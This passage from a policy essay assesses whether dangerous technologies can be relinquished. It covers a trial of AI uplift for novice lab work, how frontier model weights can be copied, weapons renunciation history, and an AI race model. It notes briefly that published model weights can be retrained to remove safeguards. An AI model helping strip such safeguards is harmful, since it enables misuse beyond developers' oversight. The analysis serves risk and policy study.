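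Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three central tasks as the main result before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

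So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore added a Bayesian analysis, which pools the evidence from all five tasks to estimate a range of plausible effects. It suggests that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a harmful effect) to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they chose it after seeing the results. Still, it makes a very large benefit unlikely for beginners using the models of that summer.

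It is not clear that a lack of tacit knowledge was what stopped people. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard, since students normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without models managed it. In the DNA assembly task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, which is a failure of written knowledge that better models could correct. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which would fit with some of the missing skill being easier to show than to describe.

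The trial's results could overstate or understate the risk. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and set the steps as separate tasks, so participants who succeeded had not shown that they could do the whole job unaided. But models and people's skill in using them have improved since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. A company can reasonably take that precaution even if a trial later finds no clear effect.

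Most other public studies of this kind test work done at a desk. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience to do longer computing tasks. Such tests can measure whether a model makes up for missing written knowledge, but they don't test laboratory work.

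### Malicious software and frontier AI

Ordinary malicious software comes closest to Joy's description. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, wrote a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He needed no special materials. Programmers can also acquire skill much faster than people who have to wait for cells to grow, because they can fix a mistake and try again within minutes.

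The most damaging attacks can take far more expertise, but only the first time. WannaCry, which locked computers in British hospitals in 2017, spread using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. Whoever released WannaCry did not need the agency's skill, because they could reuse the finished tool.

Frontier AI combines this ease of copying with a manufacturing stage more like that of nuclear weapons. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Running far fewer chips for longer is impractical, since a training run that occupies 100,000 chips for 100 days would keep 100 chips busy for more than 270 years. A few factories make virtually all of the most advanced chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory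 and for the machines that print the circuits. Chips are therefore a chokepoint too, although they are harder to control than fissile material, since Barnett considers chips already sold much harder to track than new ones.

Training also takes tacit knowledge, and relatively few people can advance the frontier. But the product of their skill is stored in the weights, so someone who obtains the weights has the finished product. Soviet engineers who had Fuchs's description still had to learn how to make the parts. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a cluster of a few chips can run them. Such a cluster can run only a few copies at a time, so a thief would not gain the developer's capacity to run a model on a huge scale.

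The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. The lag between the best closed models and open models of equal ability therefore roughly measures how long the cost of training keeps a capability from the public. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. That estimate is a year old and comes from general tests, so it may not hold for a particular dangerous skill, and a developer could decide not to publish its weights. Still, a lag anywhere near that long gives much less protection than the years it took states to copy the bomb. Users can also retrain a model with published weights to remove its safeguards.

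The chokepoint weakens as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a model of equal ability would take only 100 in a little over six years at the low estimate, and in less than two at the high one. This assumes that the trend continues, and the leading companies will have moved past today's level of ability by then. But if today's level is enough to do great harm, it will still be dangerous when better models exist.

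Joy was therefore wrong about making a powerful AI, which takes far more than knowledge, and closer to right about copying one.

### The effect on the many-actors argument

The history of nuclear weapons contradicts the premise that knowledge alone is enough to build one. It also weakens the premise that knowledge cannot be undone, because skills disappear when people stop practising them, even if the documents survive. As long as fissile material stays scarce, the number of actors able to build nuclear weapons will be close to the number of states that can produce the material.

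The biological evidence bears mainly on s, the share of attempts that succeed. In the trial, nine of 153 beginners, or about 6%, completed the central tasks. In the earlier invented case, where each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year, a 6% success rate would give a 95% chance of at least one success in fifty years. But an attacker would also have to obtain a dangerous organism, work unnoticed and spread the result. If each of these three hurdles stopped nine people in ten, s would fall to 0.006% and the fifty-year chance to about 0.3%. The true s would be somewhat higher than this calculation gives, because people who clear one hurdle are probably better than average at the others.

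By the same arithmetic, even a modest benefit from AI could matter. Nobody has shown that models raise the chance of success by a factor of 1.4 at each of four stages, but if they did, s would nearly quadruple. Models might also increase the number of people who try, since a larger share of the trial participants who had them started the tasks.

For AI, the evidence supports the premises that anyone can copy a dangerous model and that a great many people will come to have it, at least once a developer publishes the weights or loses control of them. Whether each person could cause mass harm depends on what they want to do with the model. Attacking computers may require little else, but making a pathogen still requires a laboratory and the skill to work in one.

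## How biological and chemical weapons were given up and nuclear weapons kept

Governments have the money, laboratories and skilled staff that a lone attacker lacks, so a government that goes without a weapon it could build has usually chosen to. Joy called one such choice, the American abandonment of biological weapons in 1969, "a shining example of relinquishment". In his account, the United States realised that it would be safer without these weapons because they took enormous effort to create but rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them. The Nixon administration's declassified papers support part of this account.

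### Nixon's decision

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. By 1969 it held agents that kill people, agents that only make them ill, and agents that destroy crops. Protest was growing against both biological and chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve agent test, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

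On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a full review of biological and chemical weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), an edition of the declassified papers, shows that Laird was worried about the criticism he expected. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May.

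According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the papers, a group from several departments had to write the report, but the Defense Department submitted its share late and Kissinger extended the deadline to October. The American ambassador to the United Nations warned him that the delegation would be in difficulty if the government still had no position. Laird wanted officials to stop using the abbreviation "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together. Treating the programmes separately allowed the president to give up one and keep the other.

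Scientists pressed the government to give up biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard, sent him studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little use. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, reported in October that a panel of scientists wanted the United States to renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. He advised publicizing the decision widely to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

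The National Security Council staff rated the weapons poorly in their summary of the study for a meeting on 30 October. A small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles at little expense, but nobody could confidently predict or confine the effects. The agents also decayed, so maintaining the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, meant replacing 16 tons a year at a cost of $800,000.

The staff also did not think that biological weapons deterred anyone. The United States might not detect a biological attack, or might never learn who had carried it out, and retaliating with biological weapons would take too long to have any effect. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, both sides would use nuclear weapons, and biological ones would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Agents that only sicken people might help in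 a first strike on a poor country with no defences and no means of escalating, but keeping them would still hurt the United States politically.

The staff set out four options: keep a full capability, keep only the non-lethal agents, continue research for both attack and defence, or restrict research to defence. Every agency favoured the last option except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), who may have wanted to keep more. The last option was also the only one that would let the United States support a treaty Britain had proposed that August.

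Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he presented it as one of several "major initiatives in the disarmament field". In his written statement he warned of the "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States formally renounced every method of biological warfare, lethal or not, and Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Researchers could still work on defences such as immunisation, and could study offensive uses as far as that work required.

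Nixon kept a stockpile of chemical weapons for retaliation. He reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal ones first and extended the promise to incapacitating ones, but he exempted tear gas and herbicides. Wampler says Nixon ended the offensive chemical programmes too, which the memorandum contradicts. According to the staff summary, some officials wanted to keep chemical weapons because nerve agents act within minutes on a battlefield. If Soviet troops used them in Europe, American soldiers would have to fight in masks and heavy clothing, and replying in kind would force the attackers to wear them too. Opponents answered that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack.

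This split is the best clue to what decided the matter. The same officials considered biological and chemical weapons in the same months, with the same nuclear deterrent in place. Public protest was, if anything, stronger against chemical weapons, which had killed the sheep. Protest started the review but did not decide its outcome. Nixon gave up only biological weapons, which his advisers thought useless in war.

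A separate decision on toxins followed. Toxins are poisons produced by living organisms, but they act like chemicals and do not multiply in the victim. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 85* ordered a review of them. According to Wampler, the stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial poison that makes people ill. The Joint Chiefs thought only this incapacitating poison deserved further research. To continue making toxins, the army would have had to keep growing bacteria in bulk, which would have been hard to reconcile with the November announcement. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins as well, including any that chemists might learn to synthesise.

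### How far the papers support Joy

They clearly support him on one point. The National Security Council staff wrote that "virtually any industrial nation" could produce biological agents. But the staff mentioned this when describing the threat to the United States, and did not argue that giving the weapons up would stop others from copying them. They argued for renunciation on the grounds that the weapons offered no military advantage and would harm the country politically.

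*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Ed Regis, gives more weight to the fear that other countries would imitate the United States. It suggests that American planners expected hostile poor countries to acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this reading, Nixon's renunciation sent a misleading message that such weapons were not worth the effort, when secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale.

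The staff summary makes deliberate deception unlikely. It was top secret, so it could not have been meant for foreign governments, yet its writers also called the weapons useless. The trials do not contradict that judgment, because a weapon can kill huge numbers of people and still add nothing for a country that already has thousands of nuclear warheads. Fear of imitation may well have influenced Meselson and others, since a country with a nuclear arsenal has the most to lose if its enemies find a cheap equivalent, and a ten-page summary does not include everything people said. But Joy presents this fear as the main reason, when it was at most a supporting one.

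Nixon also gave up little by making the decision. The day after announcing it, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that neither considered it a great sacrifice.

The CIA did not fully carry out Nixon's order to destroy all biological weapons stocks. Wampler reports that the agency secretly kept a small collection that included smallpox and 100 grams of anthrax. The army's anthrax stock came to more than 200 pounds. In 1975, the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, questioned former officials about the CIA's stocks. Thomas Karamessines, who had run the agency's covert operations, said he had understood that the agency might have a small amount. Richard Helms, its former director, said he had known about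 Nixon's decision.

Permitting defensive research also left a risk. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Wampler quotes a newspaper report that the powder was almost indistinguishable from what the old American programme had made. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself before being charged, and a review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Tucker's history of the renunciation, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), argued that the reasoning behind it could help a government facing biological terrorism. If the FBI was right, the attacks show that a country can give up a weapon while its scientists keep both the organism and the skill to misuse it.

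### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The British proposal that Nixon endorsed became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. Because the ban is defined by purpose, it covers organisms that nobody has yet invented, but it also means that an anthrax culture may be legal or illegal depending on how its owner intends to use it.

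The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. American officials accepted this in 1972 partly because they doubted that anyone could check compliance, and partly because they had found biological weapons useless and thought a cheat would gain little from them.

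Soviet leaders considered biological weapons useful. Shortly after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, they greatly expanded their biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside a new organisation, Biopreparat, which claimed to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. It prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war, and former officials have said that it designed some weapons for long-range missiles.

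Outsiders first saw signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years Meselson and others found that explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme to British intelligence. American and British teams visited some of its sites in 1991. The next year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and a team led by Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. That autumn Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its main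 military laboratories, so outsiders still do not know whether all the work stopped.

Wampler suggests that American behaviour helped motivate the Soviet programme. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme claimed that spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The CIA's hidden stocks and the permission to study offensive uses gave Soviet officials more reason to think that the Americans had never stopped, and some of them probably did believe this. But the Soviet expansion was under way before the CIA's stocks became public in 1975, so that revelation cannot have started it, though it may have helped officials justify continuing.

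The Soviet Union did not follow the American example of giving up biological weapons. The United States lost little militarily, since it had never relied on them to deter a biological attack. If biological weapons had been as useful as nuclear ones, two decades of undetected Soviet cheating might have been disastrous. The Soviet case also shows that usefulness is partly a matter of judgement, since two governments with large nuclear arsenals reached opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

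Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the later 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and no replacement has been adopted. Wampler reports that the Bush administration doubted the protocol would detect violations and feared it would expose defensive research and companies' confidential information.

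### Chemical weapons

The American and Soviet armies kept large stocks of chemical weapons until the end of the Cold War. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of those they had. Nixon had kept the American stockpile for a war in central Europe, which was becoming less likely as Soviet forces withdrew.

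The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the use, production and possession of chemical weapons. Unlike the biological convention, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members must declare any chemical weapons and any factories that made them, and destroy both while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit civilian plants that handle chemicals on the convention's lists. A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, though no member has ever done so.

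Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared total in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. No other treaty has eliminated a whole declared category of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared, but they may not find those it conceals. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates more than a thousand, in the suburbs of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria's government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The declaration was incomplete, and international investigators later held the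 government responsible for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and for several chlorine attacks. After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors to look for what was left. The convention can forbid the use of chlorine as a weapon, but no government will agree to destroy its stocks because cities need chlorine to purify water.

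Syria was not the only case. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state. A local woman died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. In 2024 the OPCW found tear gas, which the convention forbids in warfare, in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front.

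These violations are serious but much smaller than what the treaty removed. Two armies that had each prepared to fight a whole campaign with nerve agents no longer have declared stocks for one. A state can probably still hide enough poison for an assassination or a raid on a town.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

Governments had tried to put nuclear weapons under international control long before either convention. In early 1946 the American government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, to draft a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company, led the committee's team of consultants, and Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics and many of the ideas.

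The consultants first rejected a ban enforced by inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium. If nations could own such plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with them. A government could follow the rules for years and then take the material for bombs.

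They proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Nations and companies could still do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, so inspectors would not need to determine its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants on theirs and time to react before it could build a bomb. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and eventually give up its bombs.

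The consultants thought operators could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in material that made it useless for weapons, and their plan relied on this to let nations run some reactors of their own. Denaturing later turned out to be much less effective than they had believed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country first ban the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

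Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and was never adopted.

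Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch's sanctions doomed the plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The second claim seems stronger, because Stalin had given the bomb the highest priority since Hiroshima and already had the American design from Fuchs. Dropping the sanctions would have removed a quarrel about the veto without giving him a reason to stop building the bomb. Both governments believed the bomb could decide a war, and neither had a substitute for it.

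### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and South Africa

In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an attempt to stop the number growing. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, all of which had tested one before 1967.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours are abstaining too, and a promise from the nuclear powers, with no deadline, to negotiate disarmament "in good faith". For allies such as West Germany and Japan, American protection was at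 least as important, because it gave them much of the security they might otherwise have sought from their own bombs.

The bargain has kept the weapons to far fewer states than Kennedy expected. Nine now have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But the bargain has not led the nuclear powers to disarm. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nine has signed it.

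South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It made six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was fighting Cuban and Soviet-backed forces in Angola and apartheid had left it without reliable allies. If the country was about to be overrun, its leaders planned to reveal the bombs to frighten Western governments into helping.

When F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The country no longer had an enemy to deter with its nuclear bombs, and keeping them hindered his effort to end its isolation. He ordered their destruction, and technicians had dismantled them by the time South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Some critics suspect that he also did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. The timing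 is consistent with that motive, but the fact that the bombs no longer served a purpose is enough to explain the decision.

De Klerk kept all this secret until March 1993, so no outsider watched the work. IAEA inspectors had to reconstruct it afterwards from production records and from the uranium, which South Africa had kept. They found no sign that any uranium was missing. During the same years South Africa ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, although it had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975. That programme came to light mainly through investigations and testimony in the 1990s.

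Three other states gave up weapons they had inherited. When the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and by the end of 1996 all of them had been moved to Russia. Russia had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine never had a usable deterrent, though it might have built one eventually. In return for Ukraine giving up the warheads, Russia, Britain and the United States assured it in 1994 that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Any government thinking of disarming in return for a promise now has to consider what happened to Ukraine.

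### The position in late 2026

The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, roughly a sixth of the Cold War peak. Russia and the United States own nearly nine-tenths of them. Both cut their arsenals through a series of treaties. The last, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each send inspectors to the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

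New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead, and Russia then said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. No treaty has replaced New START, so the American and Russian arsenals, the two largest, are under no legal limit and neither country has a right to inspect the other's. Each could increase its deployed force fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto missiles it already has. American officials want China in any new agreement. China, which had about 600 warheads in 2025 and is building more, has refused to negotiate while the United States and Russia have so many.

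The chemical and biological conventions are both still in force, and almost every state belongs to them.

### Four factors compared

| | Biological weapons (United States, 1969) | Chemical weapons (1993) | Nuclear weapons (great powers since 1946) | Nuclear weapons (South Africa, 1989–91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very low, in American eyes | Moderate, and falling as the Cold War ended | Very high | Low once the Angolan war ended |
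| Substitutes | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear and modern conventional weapons | None | None, but less need for one |
| Ease of imitation | Fairly easy for an industrial state | Fairly easy for an industrial state | Hard, because of the materials | Hard, because of the materials |
| Ability to check | Poor | Good for declared stocks, weaker for hidden ones | Good for materials and large plants | Good, even afterwards |
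| Result | Given up alone, then by treaty | Given up by treaty | Kept, with limits on their spread | Given up alone |

Military value best fits the pattern of which weapons states gave up and which they kept. States gave up biological and chemical weapons once they thought them useless or no longer needed, and kept nuclear weapons, which they believed their survival depended on. Military value here has to mean what each government believed it to be, because governments judged it differently. The Soviet Union, for example, thought biological weapons were worth a large secret programme.

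Ease of verification is the worst explanation for which weapons states agreed to give up. Biological weapons are the hardest of the three to monitor, yet states banned them first. Nuclear weapons are much easier to monitor, and the great powers have kept them. When a weapon seems useless, a government can sign a treaty banning it without worrying much about whether others will cheat. Verification better explains whether states kept their promises. The largest known violation was hidden under the biological convention, which has no inspectors, while members of the chemical convention destroyed their declared stocks under supervision.

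When a weapon is easy to copy, states have reasons both to give it up and to keep it. A leading state has good reason not to pioneer a weapon that others can copy cheaply, which is the lesson Joy drew from the US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. But if many states can make the weapon, each has more potential cheats to fear. By contrast, few countries could make nuclear weapons. This made the United States reluctant to give up its monopoly in 1946, but it also allowed a small group of suppliers to slow their spread later.

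Military value is harder to separate from the presence of a substitute, because the two usually went together. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons worthless largely because the United States had nuclear weapons, and he might have decided differently if it hadn't. South Africa is the exception, because it gave up its nuclear weapons when the threat receded, even though it had no other weapon that could do the same job and no ally that had promised to protect it.

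## How commercial demand affects restraint

Governments mostly gave up weapons they no longer found useful. Joy expected the GNR technologies to be harder to give up because products that sell are useful to their buyers. The Manhattan Project began as a race against an enemy. There was no such enemy in 2000, but Joy thought habit, desire and "our economic system" would drive GNR development instead.

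### How a market keeps a technology going

When a government closes a weapons laboratory, the only customer it has to satisfy is itself. A commercial technology may have millions of customers who would each lose something if it disappeared. They can lobby against a ban or buy the technology from a country that allows it.

Investors fund a technology before there is much to sell, and a halt wipes out their investment. Their money also funds related research. Joy expected molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative" and to draw investment into all of nanotechnology, so people buying faster chips would have paid for some of the research that could lead to gray goo. People who earn their living from a technology have little reason to publicize its risks, and Joy remarked that there was no profit in doing so.

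If only one firm stops developing a dangerous technology, it loses its customers to competitors. The technology still arrives, perhaps a few months later, so the firm has lost much of its business for very little safety. States have the same problem with weapons, but the United States could give up biological weapons and still rely on nuclear ones, while a company with one product has no alternative.

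Buyers also tend to enjoy a technology's benefits at once, while the harms are uncertain and may fall on other people years later. Joy described a series of "small, individually sensible advances" that add up to great power and great danger, and no single step in such a series looks worth refusing. When Joy took his fears to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis answered that humans would merge with machines gradually and get used to the changes, a prospect he was at peace with. But as people gradually get used to a technology, they also come to depend on it and find it too hard to give up.

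Commerce can also encourage restraint. Companies drop products that do not sell, and customers can refuse them, as Joy saw the public starting to do with unlabelled genetically modified food. Companies also need licences and a good reputation, and people they harm can sue them. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme faced none of these constraints. Joy's claim is therefore plausible for technologies in strong demand, but not for everything a company makes.

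### A model of the race

Pressure from rivals is the easiest part of this argument to model formally. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and they note that the model also fits other contests in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

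A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more as μ increases. If μ is small, cutting corners can decide the race, and if it is large, the most capable team will usually win whatever the others do.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

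s = μ / (en)

as long as that is below 1. Otherwise they take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
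|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk. When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, so the risk is high when the race is close.

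Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 that know nothing of each other's capability choose s = 0.5, and each can expect a value of 0.25 by its own standards. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5. Neither team can reach that value by taking more care alone, because it would probably lose.

The model leaves out factors that could raise or lower the risk. It assumes that a disaster destroys everything each team values, but a real company bears only part of the harm it does to strangers, so it might take fewer precautions than the model predicts. However, a market usually has room for several sellers, which makes losing the race less damaging, and careful work may attract customers as well as slow a firm down. The model also includes no regulator and no agreements between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

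The model's most important omission for relinquishment is the option to leave the race, so it covers only how carefully people build a technology and not whether they build it.

### Recombinant DNA, edited embryos and mirror life

Some people in the industry go further than Joy and believe that any profitable technology will inevitably be developed. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, attributes this view to Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and has declared the future of AI "already written". Drago, who co-founded another technology company, replies that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Mechanize's view suits its business, but it could still be true. Three cases from biology partly test the view, because commercial demand differed among them.

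In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other would have made DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, able to multiply inside bacteria. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safety measures matched to its risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the danger came to look smaller than people had feared.

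The moratorium was easy to keep because it was short, it covered only part of the field, and the people who observed it had asked for it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those relied on public grants. There was also nothing yet to sell, though that soon changed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and insulin from engineered bacteria reached American patients in 1982. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg thought such a meeting would be harder to repeat because many scientists now worked for companies. Asilomar shows that researchers can pause before a market exists. The pause ended for other reasons, so the case can't show whether commercial demand would have ended it.

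Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists called for a fixed-term global moratorium on such births, but no international body imposed one. Most countries with relevant rules already had a ban, however. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited the practice, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Some countries still allow researchers to edit embryos that nobody will implant, so the restraint limits use of the technique but doesn't stop people from learning more about it.

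Restraint on heritable genome editing has held since 2018, apart from a third child from He Jiankui's own experiment. One reason is that few people need the technique. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Other reasons are that fertility clinics need licences and that a mistake would injure an identifiable child. The market could grow if parents wanted to lower their children's risk of common diseases or choose their traits. In 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. If demand keeps growing, heritable editing will become a much better test of Joy's claim.

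Mirror life has had the least demand of the three. Many molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and nearly all life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it.

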